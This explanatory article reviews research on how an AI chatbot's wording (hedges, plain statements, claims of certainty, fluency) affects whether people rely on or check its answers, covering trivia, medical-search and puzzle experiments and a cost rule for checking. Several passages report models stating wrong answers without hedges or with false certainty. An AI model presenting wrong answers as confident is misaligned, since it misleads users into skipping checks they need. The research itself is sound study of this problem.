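# How confident wording and presentation reduce human checking of AI answers

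## What checking an AI answer involves, and why wording could affect it

AI chatbots answer questions in fluent text that may be right or wrong. People cannot look everything up, so they decide whether to check each answer, mostly without noticing. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have studied how much an answer's presentation affects that decision, including whether it hedges, how long and polished it is, whether it comes with reasoning, links or a confidence score, and how friendly the chatbot seems. They study this because a chatbot can word a wrong answer as firmly as a right one.

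Someone planning to visit a museum on Monday asks a chatbot whether it will be open. The chatbot might reply "I'm not sure, but I think it opens on Mondays", "It opens on Mondays", or "I'm certain it opens on Mondays". The first reply contains a hedge, "I'm not sure, but", which signals doubt. The second is a plain statement, and the third is a claim of certainty. (Some papers call hedges "weakeners" and claims of certainty "strengtheners".) The replies differ in expressed confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds, regardless of what goes on inside the model. Most people would guess that a busy reader would check the first reply. That guess is reasonable, but testing it requires care in deciding what counts as checking.

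### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will get things right. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the answer, in this case by setting off for the museum. Verification means checking the answer against something else, such as the museum's website, a search or one's own working. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

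Doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it do not always go together. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false AI answers. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and from reliance, and they also separate attempting a check from succeeding at it. The museum visitor may doubt the chatbot and go anyway. Or the visitor may open the website, misread the holiday hours and go, believing the answer was confirmed. Somebody else may reject the answer without checking it.

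Experimenters mostly measure reliance. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classified examined reliance, while six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Reliance is usually measured by the agreement rate, which is how often a participant's final answer matches the AI's. This rate can show almost nothing about checking. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. Ana checks every answer without error, so she accepts the 80 right ones and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben checks nothing and rejects 20 answers at random. On average, 16 of the 80 answers he accepts are wrong, and 16 of the 20 he rejects are right. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, as does a third person who already knew all the answers and never relied on the AI.

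Other measures have their own gaps. A click on a link shows that someone started to check or was curious, but not whether they read or understood the page. Counting clicks also misses readers who check from memory or in another browser tab. Counting searches catches some of those readers but also includes unrelated searches, such as those for directions or ticket prices. Self-reports record what people believe about their own behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues argue that satisfaction and self-reported confidence are poor stand-ins for appropriate reliance, and that the accuracy of the final decision is only an indirect sign of checking. They favour traces of behaviour, such as consulting a source or revising an answer. Open-ended writing tasks need a different measure of reliance. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from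 Generative AI*, used the similarity between the participant's text and the AI's.

### When a check pays

Nobody should check everything, so it helps to have a standard for when skipping a check is a mistake. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of checking, and d the share of errors that a check finds. A reader who does not check expects to lose (1 − p) × L. A reader who does check pays c every time and still loses L when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Subtract one from the other, and checking pays when

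(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Suppose that checking the museum's website takes 2 minutes, a wasted trip takes 60, and the check would catch only 90% of errors because the website sometimes omits a special closure. Then c / (d × L) = 2 / 54, or about 3.7%, and the visitor should check if the chance of error is higher than that. This threshold rises to about 18.5% if searching the website takes ten minutes, and falls below 0.5% if a wrong answer would waste a full eight-hour day. For a careless check that catches only 30% of errors, it is about 11%.

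Meteorologists have long used a closely related rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes a version in which a person can pay C for protection against bad weather that would otherwise cost L, and should pay when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. The rule for checking answers needs the extra term d because checks sometimes fail, whereas that model assumes protection always works.

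Two recent models of work with AI both compare the expected benefit of checking with its cost. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) define a "verification surplus" as the chance that the AI is wrong, times the net gain from fixing an error, times the share of errors detected, minus the cost of verifying. In their model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail, and each extra bit of checking finds fewer errors than the last. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies a similar comparison to chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A more thorough check is justified only if its extra cost is no greater than the loss it is expected to prevent, and that cost is incurred whether or not the check was needed.

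The rule ignores false alarms, where the reader checks a right answer and wrongly rejects it. Its result also depends on whose loss L measures. Huang and colleagues distinguish the worker's loss from the employer's, and show that a perfectly rational worker may skip checks that the employer would have wanted. Hardly anybody does this calculation before a museum trip, but it provides a benchmark for judging behaviour and helps identify where wording could affect the decision to check.

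Wording mostly affects checking by changing the reader's estimate of p, since the reader can't see the true value. Suppose the chatbot is wrong about opening hours 15% of the time. A check then saves an average of 0.15 × 54, or about 8 minutes, and takes 2. If "I'm certain" persuades the visitor that the chance of error is only 2%, the check appears to save about 1 minute, so the visitor skips it and ends up about 6 minutes worse off on average. An unnecessary hedge also wastes time, though less in this example. If the real chance of error is 1% and the hedge makes it seem like 10%, the visitor spends 2 minutes on a check that saves half a minute on average.

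A change of wording can also alter what people believe without altering whether they check. A visitor whose estimate of the error chance falls from 40% to 10% trusts the answer much more, but both figures are far above the 3.7% threshold, so the website is still worth checking. An experiment that finds a hedge lowered trust therefore leaves open whether it raised checking. That depends on where readers' estimates stood relative to their thresholds, which experimenters rarely know.

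### Calibration and discrimination

If expressed confidence affects p, it should carry information about p. It can do this in two senses, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely expressed confidence matches the rate of correct answers. When calibration is good, about 70% of the answers marked "70%" are correct. Discrimination is how well expressed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

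A chatbot that labels every answer "50%" and is right half the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its labels don't help the reader choose which answers to check. Palmer and Richardson use the same idea in their scale for weather forecasts. A person who knows only how often an event generally happens can do no better than always taking precautions or never taking them, and this strategy has a value of zero on their scale.

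If two chatbots are calibrated and equally accurate, the one with better discrimination can save its reader time. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the museum's time figures apply to every question. The first chatbot marks every answer "80%", so its reader should check them all. That takes 200 minutes, and the two errors the checks miss take up another 120, for a total of 320. The second marks 50 answers "98%", of which 49 are right, and 50 answers "62%", of which 31 are right. Its reader can skip the "98%" answers and check the rest, which brings the total, including missed errors, to about 274 minutes.

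Discrimination is also possible without calibration. If a system attaches 99% confidence to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one, a reader who has learned the pattern could check only the 97% answers. But a newcomer who takes the numbers at face value will skip every check, because a 3% chance of error falls below the museum threshold. Calibrating a model's wording on average therefore does not guarantee that readers will get better at choosing which answers to check.

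### Findings from before chatbots

Psychologists were studying how people respond to confident advice well before language models existed. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the likelihood that various stocks would go up. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable students thought they were and, in the third experiment, how many of each adviser's judgments students thought were correct. Price and Stone explain these results with a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

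Later work suggests the heuristic is narrower. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" worse than confident ones, but did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes, giving a numerical probability or saying one event was "more likely" than another. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was an adviser who seemed confident but said "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that putting a confidence interval around a numerical forecast made people, if anything, more inclined to choose it over their own. People seem to dislike an adviser's self-doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but", more than uncertainty about the world.

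Readers also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants a short test of whether they stop to question an intuitive answer. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless certainty made sense in the situation. Participants also saw advisers as more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is encouraging, because a source has to vary its confidence to show which of its answers are more likely to be right.

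The second old finding concerns fluency, the ease with which a text is read and understood. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, ran an experiment with 229 undergraduates and 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown in colours that were easy or harder to read on a white background. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy ones true more often than chance. The colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so the students appear to have taken ease of reading as evidence of truth. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list other sources of fluency, including clear print, legible handwriting, good audio and a familiar accent.

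The colour result deserves limited weight. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found an effect of d = 0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, compared with 0.49 for repeating a statement. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of colour contrast on judged truth in two online studies, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster. Their meta-analysis suggests the effect is less robust than psychologists had believed. Chatbot prose is easy to read for different reasons (clean grammar and orderly structure), so separate studies are needed to test whether that kind of ease makes people check less.

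Automation bias, the third idea, comes from research on pilots and other people who supervise machines. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. A pilot may miss a fault because no alarm sounded, or shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm. But an unchecked answer is weak evidence of bias by itself. Huang and colleagues show that workers with no bias can stop checking because it isn't worth it to them, and that a tiny difference in how well they catch errors can make them switch from one way of working to another.

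### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of what psychologists know about advice comes from one design, and many experiments with AI borrow from it. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, usually with a number. The judge then sees an adviser's answer and gives a final one. The standard score is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If the judge first estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, is advised that it is 600 km and settles on 460 km, the weight is 60/200, or 0.3. A weight of zero means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the judge adopted it fully.

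People usually move less toward advice than they should. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates tends to be more accurate than using either alone, so the weight on advice should be about 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Judges moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested it would be good, 37% when the description was neutral, and still 32% when it suggested the advice would be poor. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) lists an adviser's high confidence and good calibration among the factors that increase the use of advice.

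In judge-adviser experiments, the judge normally commits to an answer before seeing the advice, but people who ask a chatbot often have not. Kämmer and colleagues describe several studies in which participants who made no initial estimate ended up closer to the adviser's answer. Experiments that collect a first estimate may therefore understate how much chatbot users go along with what they read.

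The other feature is that a typical judge has nowhere to look the answer up. The judge can only weigh their own opinion against the adviser's, and the weight of advice measures how far they move toward the adviser's. A judge who moves all the way has relied on the advice completely, but has not declined to check it, because they had no way to check. To study checking, an experimenter has to add a link, a search engine, or the time and materials to work the answer out, and then record who uses them.

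## The capital cities game: how people read hedges, plain statements and claims of certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game about capital cities, such as that of Palau. The researchers picked the hardest questions from the quiz site Sporcle, so that few players would know the answer and most would have to go by the wording. An AI agent called Marvin opened its reply with a phrase that real language models often produce, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and the player chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later.

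### How people read the opening words

In the first experiment, 25 people each judged 106 replies that stopped before the name of the city. They relied on 89% of claims of certainty, 86% of plain statements such as "The answer is", and just under 10% of hedges.

Many phrases fell between these extremes. People relied on "Maybe it's" 16% of the time, "I think it's" 44%, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I believe it's" 64%. With 25 people, one person's choice changes a figure by four points, so the ranking of single phrases is rough. For example, "It's very likely" scored 56%, lower than the 68% for "It is likely", even though it expresses more confidence. This is probably noise. Averages for groups of phrases are more reliable.

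People read a plain statement as confident, even though it makes no claim about its own reliability. This is reasonable between humans. Speakers often say when they are unsure, so a listener can assume they stand behind a statement made without a hedge. Going by these figures, training a chatbot only to stop claiming certainty would change reliance very little, because people would still read its plain statements as confident. Deleting "I'm certain" from a wrong answer would lower reliance by about three percentage points, whereas opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" would lower it by more than 80.

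*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a similar result from a different task. Participants watched recordings of a puzzle game in which a human who can't see the board tells an AI which piece to place. The AI's ordinary messages expressed no doubt. Participants rated its apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100 and said they would accept 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its right ones, although only 36% of the moves were right. Another group saw the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece added. The AI's apparent confidence stayed the same, but acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%, presumably because people could check the description against the instruction.

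Plain statements matter so much because models mostly produce them. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. Without special instructions, the models attached a confidence phrase to at most 5% of their answers. When prompted to explain their reasoning or state their certainty, they made more claims of certainty than hedges, and 47% of the answers with a claim of certainty were wrong. The researchers traced part of this overconfidence to human raters' dislike of hedges. The 47% error rate is out of date, since those models are far behind current ones.

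Newer models still hedge too rarely. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models that anyone can download on 142 factual questions, each asked in a clear form and again with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75% carried no hedge. Only 2% used an assertive word such as "definitely", and the other 73% were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely". Claims of certainty have become rare in these models, but the experiments with Marvin suggest that their absence does little to protect readers.

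### Fifty rounds with a score

The next three experiments added a score and feedback. A player who relied on Marvin gained a point if the answer was right and lost a point if it was wrong, and looking it up scored zero. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, relying earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only when p is above 50%. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on it, or never did, would finish on zero.

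Under this scoring, looking up scores one point less than accepting a right answer, and accepting a wrong answer scores two points less. A player should therefore look up only if the chance of error exceeds 1/2, whereas the museum visitor's threshold was 3.7%. Accepting an answer that is 60% likely to be right is good play in the game, but would be careless when planning a trip.

Each version had 25 new players, who played 50 rounds and learned the result of their choice after each one. Throughout the first version, Marvin used claims of certainty only when right and hedges only when wrong. Players mostly read the phrases correctly from the start, relying on 94% of claims of certainty and 7% of hedges in the early rounds. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and 1%. Players made the right choice in 97% of all rounds.

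In the second version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with claims of certainty during the first 20 rounds, and its wording matched its accuracy in the remaining 30. Players relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers. They chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones. In the third version, Marvin instead hedged five right answers in the early rounds. Players chose correctly in 66% of those rounds and 98% of the later ones.

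The behaviour behind the 73% figure was reasonable under the game's scoring rule. About 66% of the early claims of certainty accompanied right answers, or roughly ten right and five wrong. Relying on all of them would have earned five points, and looking them all up would have earned none, so a player who couldn't tell which were wrong did best to accept every one. A player who always followed the wording would have chosen correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%, and players actually managed 76%. The early losses came from Marvin's misleading wording, and players could have avoided them only by knowing some geography.

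The later rounds are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because players could then have scored perfectly by following the wording. Those who had seen the five confident errors still chose wrongly in 14% of these rounds, or about four times in 30. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with a baseline of 3%, so some had begun to discount hedges too. But hedged answers made up about half of the later rounds, so this reliance would explain only four or five of the 14 percentage points. Most of the other errors must have been looking up answers that were right. By this estimate, early overconfidence mainly left players too cautious, and misplaced reliance was a smaller lasting effect.

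### What the button measured

Nobody in the game looked anything up. Pressing the button took no longer than relying on Marvin, and it scored zero, whereas a real search would usually have produced the right answer. This makes the button closer to "pass" than to verification. Button presses measure reliance, by showing whether a phrase made someone unwilling to risk a point on the answer, but they don't show whether the same person would have spent two minutes checking a website. The score also had no effect on pay, and the researchers told players so.

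The samples were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who were clicking at random. This aim was sensible, but the score was also the outcome of interest, so the filter will have raised the accuracy figures and may have removed attentive people who read the phrases in an unusual way. The gap between hedges and plain statements in the first experiment is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain it. They could more easily explain the difference between 86% and 98% in the later rounds.

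The 97% in the matched version needs the most care. There, a hedge meant that the answer was wrong and a claim of certainty meant that it was right, without exception. In the terms used earlier, the wording had perfect discrimination, so players could ignore the geography and simply learn a two-word code. They showed that they can use an excellent signal, but real hedges are a much poorer one. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%. A player of the capital cities game could still profit from that, by relying on the unhedged answers and passing on the rest. A museum visitor could not, since a 40% chance of error is more than ten times the visitor's threshold. (Many of the questions were deliberately incomplete, so these error rates are higher than most users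 would meet.)

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges that marked wrong answers less reliably. When moves came with a description and no hedges, people accepted 57% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones. In one condition the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, added hedges to about half of the wrong ones. Acceptance fell to 36% for wrong moves and 74% for right ones. In another condition they placed the same hedges wherever the model reported high uncertainty, and people accepted 50% of wrong moves and 60% of right ones. This was worse than using no hedges, because acceptance fell by 19 percentage points for right moves and only 7 for wrong ones. These participants also only said what they would do, although their options included asking the AI to explain or verify its choice.

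### Does early overconfidence leave a lasting mark?

Zhou and colleagues describe the incomplete recovery as a possible long-term harm, though their game lasted only thirty rounds in one sitting. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had already seen the pattern in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using a game that showed confidence as percentages instead of phrases and paid real money instead of points. Participants judged whether an AI's answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. One group saw five confident wrong answers after ten ordinary rounds. They bet about 5 cents on average and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that did not see those five answers. Five right answers with low confidence reduced bets less, but reduced earnings nearly as much.

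The researchers then varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. After nine, people judged the AI correctly 72% of the time up to round 40 and 84% from then on, while people who had seen no such errors stayed at 92%. Average bets rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, so people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones recovered faster than their trust in the AI.

While preparing this experiment, the team first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money. The team counted this as misconduct and switched to questions about fictional matters, which nobody could look up. Evidently, some people did check answers when they had a search engine and a few cents at stake.

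The best evidence against lasting harm from an overconfident AI comes from an experiment in which people learned to correct for its exaggerated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, using only its confidence score. Participants received feedback after each round and a one-cent bonus for each correct judgement. When the scores were consistently too high, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% reached by a group with unbiased scores.

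The two results are compatible. Li and Steyvers's overconfident AI still gave clearly higher scores to its right answers, so participants only had to move their cut-off from about 50% to about 75%. Marvin's five confident errors looked just like its confident right answers, and then the errors stopped. A player who had learned that Marvin's claims of certainty were wrong a third of the time had to notice that this was no longer true. A steady bias is easier to correct for than changing reliability, and chatbots may be more like Marvin because updates can change how reliable they are. But people do not always learn even a steady pattern. When Li and Steyvers reversed the scores, so that low confidence meant a right answer, 44% of participants failed to adapt.

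All of these experiments gave participants prompt feedback, which chatbot users seldom get. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%. The learning seen in the capital cities game may therefore be close to a best case, since people who never find out that a confident answer was wrong have no reason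 to become more cautious.

### The same phrase from a different source

The same phrase can have a different effect depending on what else the speaker says. In a follow-up study, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played with two agents that shared a set of moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". One agent otherwise made claims of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and the other otherwise hedged, with phrases such as "I don't know". People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually hedged, because the phrases sounded more confident by comparison.

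The same people rated the hedging agent as less competent than the confident one (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35), and fewer were willing to work with it again (40%, against 74%). They trusted the hedging agent less overall, but relied on it more when it used the phrases that both agents used. A company that chose between the two on user ratings would pick the confident one.

How people read these phrases also depended on the subject. In a separate experiment with 50 people, participants relied on 90% of claims of certainty about mathematics and 83% of those about law. They relied on 15% of hedged answers about mathematics and 7% of those about law, so they disregarded hedges about twice as often in mathematics.

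People may expect a computer to be good at calculation and so give less weight to its hedges there. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" had a much smaller effect, raising reliance by under 2% on average. Reliance differed by as much as 30% between people whose opinions of the greeting agent's competence had changed in different ways, but the researchers did not control those opinions, so the opinions may have affected reliance or the reverse. In all these experiments the researchers hid the answers, so people had little to go on except the phrase and its context.

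### Hedges in other languages

Languages differ in how often their speakers hedge, and a phrase that people use all the time is weaker evidence of doubt. Researchers examined how models worded their replies in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They left Mandarin out of the game because the models produced hardly any hedges in it. For French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people each who spoke both that language and English. Each participant judged 30 replies in each of their two languages, so the researchers could compare the same people's judgments in English and the other language.

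The models hedged most in Japanese, but this may not make Japanese users safer, because participants relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. They also relied on 79% of claims of certainty in Japanese, compared with 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. Literal translation is a poor guide to how people will read a phrase. Raters who reported advanced proficiency in the language judged the French and German equivalents of "I think it's" to be moderately confident, and the Japanese equivalent to be weak.

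The researchers combined these figures with error rates to estimate the risk of overreliance. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was wrong 11.3% of the time in English and 14.9% in Japanese when it claimed certainty. Multiplying by the reliance rates gives a 7.5% chance that a user accepts a wrong answer in English and 11.7% in Japanese, about one and a half times as high. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 25% and 55%. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is fair when they can't see the answer. It covers only replies that contain a claim of certainty, and a model may make fewer of these in Japanese, so the total number of wrong answers that Japanese users accept could be higher or lower than these percentages suggest.

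## The medical search experiment: whether "I'm not sure, but" makes people check

Players of the capital cities game saw only the opening words of each reply and could not look anything up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested similar hedges in conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked 404 people eight medical questions, gave most of them a search assistant whose full answers came with links, and let everyone search the web.

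### What participants saw

The questions had yes-or-no answers that few lay people would know, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles (no). The researchers took the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and attributed them to a fictional "AI system A". They picked questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw the AI's answers without hedges. The second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half. The fourth had no AI and answered the questions however they liked. The researchers also chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

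Each hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" and left the rest of the answer as it was, in plain statements with links. One question asked whether a drug was approved for asthma before it was approved for a sinus condition. The unhedged answer began with "No", while the hedged one gave two dates and left the reader to compare them. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore come from a less clear answer rather than from doubt.

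### Agreement and accuracy

| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

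First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and significantly raised accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. People without the AI were significantly more accurate than people who saw its unhedged answers. The researchers did not test whether people without the AI also differed from the two hedged groups.

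People who never saw the AI's answers still matched 58.4% of them. Seeing the answers raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points, and first-person hedges reduced that increase by about six points. Hedges had a far larger effect in the capital cities game, where players had only the phrase to judge by and could pass at no risk. In the medical search experiment, people also had an explanation and links, and rejecting the AI's "yes" meant answering "no".

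Much of the overreliance remained when the assistant hedged. Only 33.0% of people's answers were correct when it was wrong and never hedged, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. In the first-person group, 52.0% were correct when the assistant's wrong answer opened with a hedge, so people still went along with the wrong answer almost half the time.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the hedges on particular answers. People in the first-person group were correct on 75.7% of the questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of those with unhedged ones. That difference was not significant, and both figures are well above the 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. A few hedges may have made people warier of everything the assistant told them, or the group may have contained more careful people. The similar accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers may be why Poelitz and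 colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Their summary is true within the first-person group, but not between groups.

### Doubting the answer or checking it

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. Participants could therefore have improved their accuracy by doubting the assistant at the right moments, without opening any pages. Only the records of what they did can show whether they checked.

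Reported web searches did not differ significantly between the three groups with an AI, and neither did clicks on the assistant's links. Kim and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a modest increase. The difference was clearer when comparing answers within the first-person group, where people reported searching the web for 23.0% of unhedged answers and 34.1% of hedged ones. In the impersonal group, the rise from 19.2% to 26.9% was not significant, although people spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged answers.

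Clicks on the assistant's own links did not rise with hedging in either group. If the extra searches were real, people responded to the hedges by using a search engine rather than the linked sources. That would be sensible, because someone who doubts the assistant has some reason to doubt its choice of sources too. But the searches are self-reported, and participants in this experiment overstated how much they checked. They clicked a link on 31% to 35% of questions, depending on the group, yet said that reading the linked sources themselves had informed 64% to 72% of their answers. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it gave the same answer as the AI.

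Many people clicked or didn't click out of habit, and the wording hardly affected them. According to the appendix by Kim and colleagues, 50 of the 94 people in the impersonal group never clicked a link, and 17 clicked at least one on every question. The other 27 clicked on some questions but not others. Everyone also received the same $5 whether or not their answers were right, and people with symptoms of their own might check more. On the other hand, the researchers had discarded 38% of responses, under rules fixed in advance, to remove bots and inattentive workers, so the people who remained were probably more diligent than average.

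The largest difference in searching was between people with and without an AI. Of people without one, 92.9% reported searching the web, compared with 19.1% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. These figures measure slightly different things, because people without the AI searched to find an answer, while people with it already had one and could use its links. Still, the 74-point gap is far larger than the 11-point gap between people who saw first-person hedges and those who saw unhedged answers. People without the AI also finished faster, partly because they had no AI answer to read and rate.

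### First-person hedges, impersonal hedges and willingness to use the system

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. On the hedged answers, the impersonal wording had the larger effect. It significantly lowered agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person wording lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

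First-person and impersonal hedges differed in how they affected people's willingness to use the assistant. Intention to use it, averaged over four statements such as "I can always rely on AI system A to find information", fell from 3.25 without hedges to 2.91 with first-person hedges. It was 3.36 with impersonal hedges, significantly higher than with first-person hedges. Combined ratings of the assistant's competence, honesty and good intentions did not change significantly with either kind of hedge.

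Participants' explanations suggest a reason. When asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the assistant's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. More of the impersonal group blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Gaertig and Simmons had similarly found that people rated human advisers lower for doubting themselves, but not for describing events as uncertain.

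In this experiment, people's lower intention to use the system looks more like good judgement than a drawback, because the assistant was wrong half the time and people did better without it. For a company with a reliable assistant, it would be a real drawback, and the company would notice it sooner than the drop in unchecked errors. Impersonal hedges don't seem to lower people's intention to use the system, but they may create another problem. Kim and colleagues warn that expressing uncertainty could make a system appear more trustworthy than it is. On one of their sixteen questionnaire items, about whether the assistant was truthful, the impersonal group rated it 3.85 and the group without hedges rated it 3.45. The researchers did not test individual items, so this is only a hint.

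### The same hedges on a more accurate assistant

If an assistant is right half the time, someone who rejects its answers at random loses nothing on average, because they reject as many wrong answers as right ones. Anyone with a little knowledge will gain by rejecting the answers they doubt. Current assistants are right much more than half the time on most factual questions, so it helps to work out what effect the same hedges would have with a more accurate assistant.

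In the first-person group, hedging a right answer lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, and hedging a wrong one raised it from 43.6% to 52.0%. If a is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, hedging every answer changes the reader's accuracy, in percentage points, by

8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a.

If an assistant is right on 500 of 1,000 questions, adding "I'm not sure, but" makes readers lose 15 correct answers and gain 42, a net gain of 27. If it is right on 950, readers lose about 28 and gain about 4, a net loss of 24. The two effects cancel when the assistant is right about 74% of the time. The impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions. Readers' accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when the assistant was right and rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong. With the 95% assistant, these hedges would lead to a net loss of about 104 correct answers, and they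 stop helping once the assistant is right about 57% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, since they come from an exploratory analysis and the three-point fall on right answers could easily be noise. On the questions the assistant got right, the group that never saw a hedge scored 88.5%, slightly below the first-person group's scores on both hedged and unhedged answers. By that comparison the hedges did no harm, and on an accurate assistant they would just be useless. After a few weeks with an assistant that is nearly always right and hedges anyway, most readers would presumably stop noticing the hedges, which would then no longer make them doubt any answer, right or wrong.

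Hedges that appeared only on the 50 wrong answers would not turn readers away from correct ones, but if readers reacted as these participants did, the hedges would prevent only about four errors in 1,000 answers. That estimate is probably too low, because the participants saw hedges that carried no information. Marvin's players learned to follow hedges almost perfectly when the hedges were accurate. Random hedging can show how people respond to the words alone, but not much about how well they would use accurate hedges.

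The placement of real hedges is between random and perfect. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, when hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of the 13 right moves that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves that were not hedged rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. With so few moves, this rise may be due to chance, but it is consistent with people taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance. The medical experiment showed no sign of this, since people in the first-person group handled unhedged wrong answers better than people who saw no hedges.

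### How strong a hedge should be

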